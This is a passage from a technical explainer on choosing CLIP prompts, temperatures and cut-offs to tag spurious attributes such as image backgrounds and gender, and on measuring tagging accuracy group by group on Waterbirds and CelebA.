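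The most general pair of words was "fluid" and "ground", followed by "water" and "land". For the most specific version, Lu and colleagues averaged five narrower terms on each side, such as "sea", "lake" and "river" for water, and "farmland", "grassland" and "desert" for land. The most general pair made worst-group accuracy much lower. Lu and colleagues recommend either the plain name of the attribute or narrower terms. Yang and colleagues similarly found that vaguer example images gave worse results. However, "fluid" is such an odd word for a lake that its failure is weak evidence about the choice most users face, between "water" and "lake".

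Some images fit both values, such as a duck on a lake with trees behind it, and others fit neither, such as a gull against the sky. CLIP still assigns one of the two. A prompt for a question-answering model can include another option. When Setlur and colleagues used Llama 2 to tag online comments, they instructed it to answer "NA" if a comment mentioned none of the listed groups. The nearest equivalent in CLIP is an extra prompt for images that don't fit, and a person can then label those images by hand.

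For Waterbirds, An and colleagues added nine background descriptions to "on land" and "on water", including "in forest", "in sky", "on street", "on beach" and "with human". The longer list raised worst-group accuracy in classifying the bird from 44.94% to 61.12% with ViT-L/14, but lowered it from 66.07% to 60.33% with ViT-B/32. These figures don't show whether CLIP recognised the backgrounds better.

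Tagging with such a list would also require deciding which value each description belongs to. "In forest" clearly means land, but "on beach" and "in sky" could mean land or water, and "with human" doesn't describe a background. Most of the list describes land, so if each image got the value of its best-fitting prompt, land would have more chances to be chosen than water. It is safer to use the same number of scenes for each value.

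### The words around the value

Lu and colleagues also kept the background names fixed and changed the rest of the prompt. They ran their method on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, once with CLIP's tags and once with the true backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in classifying the bird, in percent.

| Background prompt | True backgrounds | CLIP's tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo with a … background" | 71.35 | 61.24 | 10.11 |
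| Name of the background alone | 71.04 | 56.14 | 14.90 |
| "A photo with a spurious feature," + name | 69.63 | 67.60 | 2.03 |

When the method had the true backgrounds, the wording affected only the subtraction, and accuracy varied by less than 2 points. With CLIP's tags, accuracy varied by more than 11 points. Most of the wording's effect therefore seems to come from changes in the quality of the tags. This comparison doesn't measure tagging accuracy, but it changes only the prompt, whereas Setlur and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues differ in more than the prompt.

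The best of the three prompts contains the phrase "a spurious feature", which hardly anyone would write in a caption. Imitating a natural caption doesn't reliably produce the best prompt, though it is a reasonable way to start.

The bare words "female" and "male" did better on CelebA. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 82.61% with CLIP's tags and 82.63% with the true labels. With ViT-L/14, the figures were 81.98% and 84.60%. Gender is evidently easy enough to recognise in these faces that a single word can work, at least for the smaller model.

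Class accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of the tags, though. When Lu and colleagues tagged images with a small network trained on 100 to 1,000 labelled Waterbirds images, class accuracy rose almost linearly with tagging accuracy. But An and colleagues found a case where imperfect tags worked as well as correct ones. They altered ImageNet images in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down. Naming the alteration in the prompt raised class accuracy by 1.16 points on average. Letting CLIP infer the alteration raised it by 1.17 points, even though its inferences were right only about 74% of the time in a separate test.

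### Naming the object

A prompt can describe the background alone ("a photo of a forest"), add the object in general terms ("a photo of a bird in a forest"), or name the class ("a photo of a waterbird in a forest"). An and colleagues give formulas for inferring the context with and without the class. In both, $z$ is the context, $y$ the class, $s$ the similarity between the image $x$ and a prompt, and $\tau$ the temperature.

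The version without the class, PureAttr, replaces the class name with a word like "object", as in "a photo of an object, on water":

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(z;\,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'} e^{s(z';\,x)/\tau}}$$

The version with the class, ClassAttr, writes a prompt for every combination of class and context and adds up the scores over the classes:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{s(y,z;\,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y e^{s(y,z';\,x)/\tau}}$$

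An and colleagues sum over the classes because they don't know the class, which is what they want to predict. At a low temperature, the best-fitting class dominates the sum, so the tag can still be right when CLIP gets the class wrong. If CLIP mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, "a photo of a waterbird, on water" scores highest and the tag is still "water". At $\tau = 1$, with similarities between −1 and 1, the sum behaves more like an average over the classes.

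For training images, the class is known. The sum is then unnecessary, and the same approach gives

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{s(y,z;\,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'} e^{s(y,z';\,x)/\tau}}$$

For a waterbird, this compares only the two prompts that mention a waterbird. For their test of class and attribute together, Setlur and colleagues published suitable sentences, such as "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest".

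An and colleagues measured how accurately PureAttr and ClassAttr infer the context itself. They applied each of the 13 alterations to half of the ImageNet test images and had CLIP classify each image as altered or unaltered, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is the most direct test of how wording affects tags, because the images and the model stay the same. The table shows the average and the alterations with the largest differences, in percent.

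| Alteration | With class names (ClassAttr) | Without (PureAttr) |
|---|---|---|
| Solarised | 74.67 | 88.79 |
| Elastic distortion | 72.03 | 60.00 |
| Greyscale | 84.67 | 74.26 |
| Average of all 13 | 74.28 | 73.83 |

The averages are almost equal, but on single attributes the two versions differed by as much as 14 points. PureAttr was better for seven alterations and ClassAttr for five, with one tie. This suggests testing both versions on the attribute in question.

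An and colleagues applied the alterations without regard to class, so upside-down photographs were no more common among dogs than among cars. The experiment therefore could not reveal errors that depend on the class, which are the main worry in a dataset with a spurious correlation.

Naming the class in the prompts could make such errors rarer or more common. If the prompts mention only the background and CLIP associates water with waterbirds, a waterbird in a forest will score higher on "water" than a landbird in the same forest. If both prompts also mention a waterbird, the bird raises both scores, so its effect partly cancels out.

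An and colleagues used heatmaps to estimate which parts of Waterbirds images affected CLIP's prediction of the bird. Adding the correct background to the class prompts raised the bird's share from 62.8% to 66.3%, while adding the wrong one left it almost unchanged. If naming the background makes CLIP attend less to it, naming the bird should make CLIP attend less to the bird when classifying the background. This evidence is indirect, since the change was small and nobody in these papers tested background prompts that name the bird.

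On the other hand, the combination of class and background in a prompt may itself affect the score. "A waterbird on water" is a more familiar description than "a waterbird in a forest", so CLIP might score it higher whatever the image shows. Suppose that for waterbirds on land, the score for "water" minus the score for "forest" averages −0.02 and is spread evenly around that value. A bonus of 0.02 for the familiar combination would then give half of these birds the wrong tag. Landbirds on water would also be mistagged more often, while the majority groups would be tagged more accurately. Overall tagging accuracy could therefore rise even as accuracy on the minority groups fell.

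Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that such effects exist. If the similarity to a combined prompt were a score for the bird plus a score for the background, adding both backgrounds to the class prompts would not change which bird scores higher. With ViT-L/14, adding them lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird from 31.93% to 10.44%, and average accuracy from 83.72% to 56.12%. With ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy from 35.36% to 49.84%. The longer sentence may explain part of the change by favouring one bird name over the other, which wouldn't matter if the class were known. Still, the size of the effect and its change of direction between models are reasons for caution.

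A general noun is the sensible default because it names the foreground object without separating the classes. Examples are "bird", "animal" for the cats and dogs in MetaShift, and "person" for CelebA when the attribute is something other than gender. For gender, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" already name the object. Adding the class, as in "a photo of a man with blond hair" and "a photo of a woman with blond hair", is worth trying, but the user should first check it on blond men, the less familiar combination.

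### Describing what is absent

Some attributes, such as a beard on a face or a chest drain in an X-ray, are either present or absent and don't have two named values. *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Ramachandran and Rattani, 2024) used CLIP to tag faces for all 40 CelebA attributes, including youth and beards. Unlike "young", "with a beard" has no obvious opposite, so it is tempting to use "a photo of a person without a beard" as the second prompt.

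"Without a beard" is a weak opposite because captions mostly describe what a picture shows, and few people would caption a portrait that way. An and colleagues ran into a similar problem and altered the ImageNet images partly because captions are unlikely to mention that a picture is upright or normally lit.

The prompt "without a beard" also contains the word "beard", which pulls its embedding towards pictures of beards. An and colleagues suggest, citing earlier work, that CLIP treats a sentence much like a bag of words, so the relations between words have little effect on the embedding. If so, "with a beard" and "without a beard" differ only by a word with no clear visual meaning, and the tag depends on a small, possibly irrelevant difference between their embeddings.

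Lu and colleagues used a negated prompt for ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which some of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch beside them. They gave BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, the prompts "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch". Worst-group accuracy on the diagnosis was 42.21% without correction, 61.11% with BiomedCLIP's tags and 65.87% with the true patch labels.

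The ISIC result is poor evidence that negated prompts are good enough for tagging images for retraining. Their method subtracts the embedding of the winning prompt, and if the two prompts have nearly the same embedding, it subtracts nearly the same thing whichever one wins. A wrong tag would then do little harm, whereas in retraining it puts the image in the wrong pseudo group.

A better second prompt describes something visible. An and colleagues paired "blurred" with "clear", "grayscale" with "colorful", and "in jpeg format" with "in high resolution". The opposite may also add an unintended meaning. "Clean-shaven" is a natural opposite of "with a beard", but it suggests a man, so it may fit a woman's face poorly. If the class is correlated with gender, the resulting errors could be correlated with the class.

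Another option is to leave the attribute out of the second prompt and compare "a photo of a person with a beard" with "a photo of a person". But adding words to a prompt can raise the similarity even when the words are meaningless. An and colleagues tested this on ImageNet images altered in two ways at once. The table shows the average similarity between the images and the prompts for their true class, multiplied by 100.

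| What the prompt adds to the class name | Upside down and colour-inverted | Greyscale and distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.39 | 26.66 |
| Wrong description | 26.28 | 26.48 |
| Random characters | 28.23 | 30.55 |
| Correct description | 30.26 | 32.15 |

Random characters raised the similarity by 3 to 4 points, more than a wrong description did. Part of this rise may come from averaging, since An and colleagues averaged several wordings in every row except the first. Whatever the cause, the scores for a plain prompt and a longer one aren't directly comparable, so the user would have to adjust the cut-off between them. For an attribute with no good visible opposite, a question-answering model that can reply "no" may work better.

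### Averaging several wordings

Instead of relying on one sentence, the user can write several for each value and average their embeddings. If $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the text embeddings, each scaled to length one, the combined embedding is

$$\bar t = \frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

CLIP then compares each image with $\bar t$ as if it came from a single prompt, so the extra sentences cost almost nothing.

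Radford and colleagues introduced a set of 80 templates for class names, such as "a bad photo of a …" and "a sculpture of a …". An and colleagues tested these templates with ViT-B/16 and found that they raised class accuracy on ImageNet from 66.72% to 68.32%. Their own method, which combines descriptions of several attributes, reached 68.80%. When they replaced the descriptions with random characters of the same length, accuracy was 67.59%, so about two fifths of their method's gain over 66.72% didn't depend on what the added words meant.

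These gains are for classes. The closest test for attributes is by Lu and colleagues, who averaged five phrases for each Waterbirds background. They added GPT-4's synonyms "forest", "mountain", "terrain" and "ground" to "land", and "ocean", "sea", "lake" and "river" to "water". Worst-group accuracy in classifying the bird rose from 61.24% to 64.96% with ViT-B/32 and from 34.11% to 38.63% with ResNet-50, but fell from 61.60% to 61.46% with ViT-L/14. As before, the prompts affect both the tags and the subtraction, and here there is no run with the true backgrounds to separate the two effects.

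Averaging can also introduce a bias between the two values. The similarity between an image and $\bar t$ is the average of its similarities to the separate prompts, divided by the length of $m$. The more the prompts differ from each other, the shorter $m$ is. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between two different prompts for the same value, then

$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

With five prompts for each value, an image might have an average similarity of 0.25 to both sets. If $c$ is 0.9 for the land prompts and 0.8 for the water prompts, the image scores about 0.261 for land and 0.273 for water. The water score is higher only because the water prompts are more varied. The difference of 0.012 is enough to matter because, in the table above, a correct description scored just 0.04 to 0.06 higher than a wrong one.

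The simplest remedy is to average the similarities themselves, which is the same as not dividing by $\lVert m\rVert$. Matching the two sets phrase by phrase also helps. If one set has "a photo of a bird on a lake" and "a blurry photo of a bird on a lake", the other should have the same two sentences about a forest.

Averaging works best for different ways of describing the same thing. The average of "forest", "street" and "desert" may not match any of the three well, so it may be better to keep such scenes as separate prompts. The choice of words can still matter after averaging. An and colleagues report that synonyms sometimes changed their results noticeably even when they averaged over several descriptions.

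### Comparing wordings on the same images

Because the published evidence is thin and varies by model, users should try several wordings on their own images. Each new wording takes only seconds. A useful first set for Waterbirds would be "a photo of a bird on water" and "a photo of a bird in a forest", the same pair without the bird, the same pair with the class name, and a pair with "lake" in place of "water". The user tags all the images with each pair and looks at those whose tag changes.

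With two wordings and two values, exactly one of the wordings is right whenever they disagree, provided that the image has a clear answer. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together. Labelling only the images on which they disagree is therefore enough to find out which wording is more accurate. If wording A is right on $a$ of these images and wording B on $b$, then over all $N$ images

$$\text{accuracy}(A) - \text{accuracy}(B) = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

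Suppose two prompt wordings, A and B, disagree on 200 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, and A is right on 140 of them and B on the other 60. A then labels 80 more images correctly, which makes it 1.7 percentage points more accurate. Checking the 200 images by hand takes ten minutes at three seconds each.

The count should be separate for each true group, because the prompt that is more accurate overall can be worse on the group that matters. For example, the 140 images on which A is right could nearly all be landbirds on land, while the 60 on which B is right include 30 of the 56 waterbirds on land. B would then be less accurate overall but much better at finding the rarest group.

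The images often show what is wrong. If most of them are shorelines, the two values need a clearer definition, and changing the wording won't help much. If the backgrounds are clear but the changes are concentrated in one class, the labels probably depend on the object as well as the background. Comparing the pair that says "bird" with the pair that names the class is a good way to check.

Several wordings can produce the same wrong tag, so agreement among them doesn't prove that the tags are right. In the ImageNet test by An and colleagues, CLIP was right about whether they had brightened an image only 57% of the time with class names in the prompts and 59% without, barely better than guessing. Some of the images on which all the wordings agree are therefore worth checking, starting with the smallest pseudo groups.

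## Turning similarity scores into tags

The softmax function turns an image's similarity scores into a soft tag, a probability for each attribute value. If $t_a$ is the prompt for attribute value $a$, and $s(x, t_a)$ is its cosine similarity to image $x$, the probability of that value is

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,\,t_a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{s(x,\,t_b)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and the sum runs over all values of the attribute. The value with the highest similarity always gets the highest probability, so a user who only wants tags can skip the softmax.

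With two values, such as water and land, the result depends only on the difference between the two similarities, $d(x) = s(x, t_{\text{water}}) - s(x, t_{\text{land}})$:

$$p(\text{water} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(x)/\tau}}$$

This is above one half exactly when the difference $d(x)$ is above zero, so picking the more similar prompt means using zero as the cut-off.

### What the temperature changes

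Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.24 to the water prompt and 0.22 to the land prompt, so $d = 0.02$. The table shows its soft tag at four temperatures.

| Temperature | $d/\tau$ | Probability of water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1/30 (multiplying by 30) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 0.5002 |

The tag is "water" in every row, but the soft tag ranges from fairly confident to almost even. CLIP's own temperature, learned in pre-training, is 0.01, according to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026). Without this scaling, soft tags carry little information, because at a temperature of 1 even the largest possible difference between two cosines, 2, gives a probability of only 0.88.

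Papers on tagging are not always clear about the temperature. Ghosal and Li include one in their formula but don't give its value. Jiang and colleagues divide by the temperature in their formula and set it to 30, which would keep every two-way probability between 0.48 and 0.52. They probably multiplied by 30 instead, because they use the same formula for the class probabilities in training, where their method gives extra weight to groups with low probabilities for the correct class. Dividing by 30 would have given all groups nearly the same probability. Their tags are the same either way, but anyone who copies the formula to make soft tags will get useless ones.

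### Why zero is an arbitrary cut-off

CLIP's training doesn't ensure that two prompts chosen later will get equal scores on an image that fits both. An and colleagues found that adding random characters to a prompt raised its average similarity by 0.03 to 0.04, more than the difference of 0.02 in the example. If the water prompt's score were raised this much on every image, its lead over the other prompt might range from 0.01 to 0.05 across a dataset. Every image would then be tagged "water", even if a cut-off of 0.03 would separate the two backgrounds perfectly.

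The pre-training data can have a similar effect. Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *OTTER* that two CLIP models predicted some pet breeds more often than others on a dataset of photographs in which every breed is equally common. They explain that classes common in pre-training tend to get inflated scores. By the same logic, "water" could get an inflated score relative to "bamboo forest" because more captions mention it.

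One way to correct such an advantage is to multiply each probability by a weight $r_a$ and rescale the results to sum to one. With two values, this moves the cut-off on $d$ from zero to

$$\tau \ln \frac{r_{\text{land}}}{r_{\text{water}}}$$

If the weight for land is three times the weight for water, the cut-off at CLIP's temperature is $0.01 \times \ln 3$, or about 0.011. The image in the example, with a difference of 0.02, would keep its tag, but one with a difference of 0.01 would change from water to land. The ideal weight for each value is its frequency in the user's dataset divided by its frequency in pre-training. The pre-training frequency is usually unknown, so users need another way to find the cut-off.

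### Matching a known frequency

If a user knows roughly how many images have a water background, they can set the cut-off to the value of $d$ that gives this number of water tags. Shin and colleagues do this for any number of classes with optimal transport, which here assigns a fixed number of images to each label while minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of the assigned labels' probabilities.

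Their example has two images and two classes, and each class must get one image. The first image has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two classes, and the second has 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary classification puts both images in the second class. The method instead puts the first image in the first class because it has the higher probability for that class. When the attribute has two values, this amounts to sorting the images by $d$, giving one tag to the required number at the top, and giving the other tag to the rest. The temperature has no effect because it doesn't change the order.

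Shin and colleagues improved zero-shot accuracy by 4.8% on average across a range of image datasets. They also present a theorem that, under certain conditions, matching the true frequencies gives the best possible predictions. This can't be right in general when the scores overlap. If every image has about a 70% chance of being on land, tagging them all "land" makes the fewest errors, but matching the frequencies would force about 30% of the tags to be "water".

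Assuming the wrong frequency can produce many wrong tags. About 26% of the Waterbirds training images have a water background, so a user who assumed 50% would tag at least 1,150 land images as "water". Most of them would be landbirds, because landbirds on land are by far the largest group, and they would greatly outnumber the 184 landbirds that are actually on water.

A known frequency can also help you choose the prompt. *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (2022) describes a method that starts with the prompt whose predictions best fit the user's estimate of the label frequencies, then trains a small add-on network to bring the predictions closer to that estimate. But a prompt can produce the right totals and still mislabel images, if it makes as many false positives as false negatives.

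This matters on Waterbirds, where CLIP produced too many tags for the rarer background in both classes. Ghosal and Li report CLIP's tagging accuracy for each group, and multiplying by the group sizes gives about 1,305 water tags, close to the true number of 1,241. But about 257 of these went to landbirds, when only 184 landbirds are on water. CLIP also tagged 65 waterbirds as being on land, although only 56 are.

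### A separate cut-off for each class

The class label of every training image is known, so waterbirds and landbirds can have different cut-offs. This is useful if the bird itself affects the background score, as Ghosal and Li's accuracies suggest. CLIP mistook land for water in about 16% of the images with a waterbird but only 3% of those with a landbird. Ghosal and Li attribute the errors on waterbirds to ambiguous backgrounds, but ambiguous land scenes should cause errors equally often with either type of bird.

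A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. It assumes that the differences $d$ within each group follow a bell curve, and that all four curves have the same width. The reported accuracies then determine where zero lies between the land and water averages, in standard deviations.

| | From the land average up to zero | From zero up to the water average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
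| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The average scores for the two backgrounds are equally far apart in both classes, but both averages are about 0.9 standard deviations closer to "water" for waterbirds. A separate cut-off for each class, midway between its two averages, would give an accuracy of about 94% in all four groups, compared with 83.9% in the worst group with a cut-off of zero. These figures are rough because one group has only 56 images.

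For waterbirds, however, the midpoint lies closer to the large group on water than zero does, so more of those images are wrongly tagged "land". The next table compares the midpoint with two other rules for waterbirds. The first row comes from the reported accuracies and the others from the bell-curve model.

| Cut-off for waterbirds | On land, tagged "land" (of 56) | On water, tagged "land" (of 1,057) |
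|---|---|---|
| Zero | 47 | 18 |
| Midway between the averages | 53 | 63 |
| Matching the true frequency | 44 | 12 |
| Fewest errors in total | 41 | 7 |

The rule that makes the fewest total errors also finds the fewest waterbirds on land. Because 95% of waterbirds are on water, tagging doubtful cases "water" reduces total errors, but it misses some of this minority group. The midpoint finds almost the whole minority group, but more than half of the waterbirds it tags "land" would actually be on water. Which rule is better depends on how the two kinds of error affect training.

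Matching frequencies within a class also takes more knowledge than matching them overall. A user may know roughly how many photographs show water but not how many waterbirds are on land. If the true share is 5%, guessing 10% would double the number of land tags, and at least half of them would be wrong.

### Fitting two curves to the scores

A mixture model estimates the cut-off from the scores alone. It assumes that the values of $d$ come from two bell curves, one for each background, and finds the averages, widths and shares that fit them best. Yang and colleagues divided their images this way, using scores from an ordinary classifier instead of CLIP. If both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$, averages $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ for water and land, and shares $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the two are equally likely at

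$$d^* = \frac{\mu_w + \mu_l}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_w - \mu_l}\,\ln\frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}$$

The first term is the midpoint. The second moves the cut-off towards the rarer value, which gives the fewest errors in total, as in the last row of the table. A user who wants to find more of the minority group can use the midpoint alone.

This method needs no labels and no known frequency, but the fit can easily go wrong. If the two curves are fitted to all the images together, they may partly reflect the two kinds of bird. Fitting each class separately avoids this, but then one curve has to describe a very small group. Among the 1,113 waterbirds, the 56 on land may form only a slight bulge at one end of the distribution. If the scores for the 1,057 on water are skewed, the best fit may use both curves for that group. A histogram of each class's scores and a few images from either side of the proposed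 cut-off will usually reveal the problem.

### Using a small labelled sample

A user with some hand-labelled images can try every possible cut-off on them and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy in the worse of the two groups within a class, or the highest average accuracy across the two. Choosing by overall accuracy would favour the majority group.

A random sample of 200 Waterbirds training images would include only two or three waterbirds on land, so it is better to sort each class by $d$ and label images from the end where the minority should be. In the bell-curve model, the 130 waterbirds with the lowest scores include about 53 of the 56 on land. Labelling these 130 images takes six or seven minutes at three seconds each, and the hand labels can replace CLIP's tags for them. In a large dataset such as CelebA, labelling a sample from each part of the sorted list would be enough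 to set the cut-off.

No one seems to have tested any of these rules directly on CLIP's attribute tags. Ghosal and Li, and Jiang and colleagues, both used the most similar prompt and tried no other cut-off. For a small minority group, checking the sorted list is probably the safest choice, since it doesn't rely on a guessed frequency or on the shape of the score distribution.

### The adaptive threshold in Spread Spurious Attribute

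*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a different threshold for each group, but for another purpose. SSA trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones to predict the attribute. When the network is confident about an unlabelled image, its prediction becomes a training label for that image. With a single confidence threshold, most of these labels come from the majority groups, and the network becomes even more biased towards them.

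SSA therefore sets the thresholds so that every group contributes about the same number of images:

1. Find the group with the fewest labelled images, $g_{\min}$, and fix its threshold at 0.95.
2. Count its labelled images, plus the unlabelled images in its pseudo group with confidence of at least 0.95.
3. For each other group $g$, choose the lowest threshold $\tau_g$ that keeps its total from exceeding this number:

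$$|D_L(g)| + |D_U(g, \tau_g)| \;\le\; |D_L(g_{\min})| + |D_U(g_{\min}, 0.95)|$$

Here $D_L(g)$ contains the labelled training images in group $g$, and $D_U(g, \tau_g)$ contains the unlabelled images that the network assigns to $g$ with confidence of at least $\tau_g$. The thresholds change during training as the network becomes more confident.

On CelebA, with 5% of the validation set as labelled data, a fixed threshold selected 45,897 images of dark-haired women but only 712 of blond men. With adaptive thresholds, each group had between 501 and 716 images, and the share of blond men rose from 0.68% to 29.5%. The next table gives the network's accuracy (%) at predicting gender in each group when 10% of the validation set was available.

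| | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 90.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 70.4 |
| Fixed threshold | 94.2 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 76.4 |
| Adaptive thresholds | 89.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 83.6 |

Accuracy on blond men rose by 7 points, while accuracy on the other three groups fell by 2 to 5 points. Nam and colleagues also divide the unlabelled images into three parts and tag each part with a network trained on the other two, so that the network doesn't just reproduce its own earlier predictions. Without this step, accuracy on blond men fell from 83.6% to 76.3%, so the step mattered about as much as the thresholds.

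SSA's adaptive thresholds only select which images the network learns from. For the final tags, SSA gives every image its most probable value, however low the confidence. CLIP is already trained, so these thresholds have nothing to balance when it tags images directly. Using them to equalise the tags themselves would be a mistake, because about half of all landbirds would be tagged as being on water.

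The value of 0.95 doesn't carry over to CLIP either. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a probability of 0.95 requires a difference in similarity of 0.029. Multiplying the scores by 30 instead of 100 raises the required difference to 0.098, and at a temperature of 1 no image can reach that probability.

The idea of learning from equal numbers of confident images could carry over to CLIP. A user could take the 50 most confident images from each of CLIP's pseudo groups, train a linear layer on their image features to predict the attribute, and tag the whole dataset with that layer. The temperature would not matter because the images are only ranked. However, Nam and colleagues did not use CLIP, and their method starts from images with correct labels, whereas CLIP's most confident tags can still be wrong.

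### Leaving uncertain images untagged

Another option is to keep a tag only if the difference is far enough from the cut-off, and leave the other images out of training. The remaining tags are more accurate, but the images left out can come disproportionately from the minority groups.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this problem for classifiers in general. On five image and text datasets, letting a model decline to answer when unsure could raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups and lowering accuracy in some of them. The effect was strongest where there were spurious correlations.

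Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, on Waterbirds. They had the models classify the birds and set a confidence threshold meant to accept 80% of the images. The threshold accepted 80% to 82% of the test images overall, but only 60% to 67% in the group with the lowest acceptance rate. Confidence tended to be lower for images where the bird and background did not match, even when the model classified the bird correctly.

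These results are about the bird, but the background tags could have the same problem if the bird affects their scores. In the bell-curve model, leaving out every image within one standard deviation of zero would remove 13% of the waterbirds on water and 48% of those on land. The pseudo group for waterbirds on land would then have almost no errors, but it would include only about 28 of the 56 images that belong there. When Roder and Schweighofer trained without any minority images, worst-group accuracy fell by more than 40 points, so losing half of the smallest group is a serious risk.

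A better cut-off would help, because if zero is a poor cut-off, an image just above it may be a clear case of land. Changing the temperature wouldn't, because with two values the softmax probability ranks the images in the same order as the size of the difference at any temperature.

Sahoo and colleagues tried measuring confidence by the higher of the two class scores instead of the difference between them, but this did not help reliably. On Waterbirds, it reduced the shortfall in the least-answered group from 13–22 points to 4–6, but raised the error rate among the accepted images by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the models, it did no better there than adding random noise to the difference.

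A small difference between the two similarities can mean that an image fits both prompts or neither. Their average may help tell these cases apart, since it should be low when neither prompt fits.

If the uncertain images have to be removed, removing the same share of each pseudo group, such as the least confident 10%, is safer than using one threshold for all groups. Labeling them by hand is better still. In the bell-curve model, about 165 waterbirds lie within one standard deviation of zero, and labeling them would take eight minutes. A third option is to keep the uncertain images and train on their soft tags.

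### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Soft tags are only useful if their probabilities are roughly right. A model is well calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% of the predictions are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

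$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\big|$$

*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration error on ordinary classification tasks for nine CLIP models, none of which used OpenAI's weights. The error was between 3.2% and 6.7% for the seven models trained on LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images or more. It was almost 27% for the other two, which were ResNet-50 models trained on much smaller collections.

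Temperature scaling reduces this error by dividing the scores by one more number, normally chosen on labelled images from the same task. Levine and colleagues instead learned the number once for each model on ImageNet and used it on other datasets. The error fell to between 1.4% and 3.1% for the LAION models and to 6.2% and 7.6% for the other two. For the two models they plot, the best number was about 1.35 and 1.55, and it barely changed with the dataset or the prompt. Dividing by 1.5 raises the temperature from 0.01 to 0.015, which lowers the probability of water from 88% to 79% for the image with similarities of 0.24 and 0.22.

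*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) supports the idea that one temperature can work for several datasets. After temperature scaling on half of the ImageNet validation set, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models, including on test images unlike those in ImageNet.

This is less certain to work for attribute tags. The four datasets that Levine and colleagues list have between 10 and 1,000 classes, while an attribute often has only two values, and none of these studies measured the calibration of background or gender tags. The average error can also be low when the error in a small group is high. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so even if CLIP were completely confident and wrong about all of them, they could add at most 1.2 percentage points to the overall error.

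Temperature scaling can't correct a badly placed cut-off either, because an image with a difference of zero gets a probability of one half at every temperature. With a labelled sample, a user can fit both the temperature and the cut-off by logistic regression:

$$p(\text{water} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha d(x) + \beta)}}$$

Here $1/\alpha$ is the temperature, and the cut-off is at $-\beta/\alpha$. Fitting a separate $\beta$ for each class accounts for the effect of the bird on the background score. The sample should be random within each class. If it contains extra images from the minority end of the list, each image needs a weight to correct for this, or the probabilities will be too high for the rarer background.

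## Measuring tagging accuracy group by group

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of tagging quality. A tagger that ignored the background and tagged every landbird "land" and every waterbird "water" would be right for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. But it would be wrong for all 240 images in the minority groups, so its tags would be useless for retraining. Two better measures are the accuracy within each true group and the purity of each pseudo group, which is the share of its images that actually belong there.

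### Published figures

The table lists published accuracies, in percent, for tagging with CLIP. A dash marks a detail missing from the paper's text, and "probably" marks a split inferred from the figures.

| Attribute | Source | Model | Prompts | Images | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | Ghosal and Li | – | – | probably training | 83.9 | 97.0 |
| Waterbirds, background | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "Bird in front of water." / "Bird in front of a forest." | – | 90.55 | 96.33 |
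| Waterbirds, background | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a bird on water" / "a photo of a bird in a forest" | probably training | 72.0 | – |
| Waterbirds, background | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | the same | probably training | 68.1 | – |
| CelebA, probably gender | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 95.01 | 99.15 |
| CelebA, gender | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 97.1 | – |
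| CelebA, gender | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | – | 95.8 | – |
| MetaShift, indoors or outdoors | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 85.3 | – |
| MetaShift, indoors or outdoors | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | – | 84.9 | – |
| CelebA, hair colour | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | probably test | 82.9 | 85.8 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | probably test | 62.7 | 73.5 |

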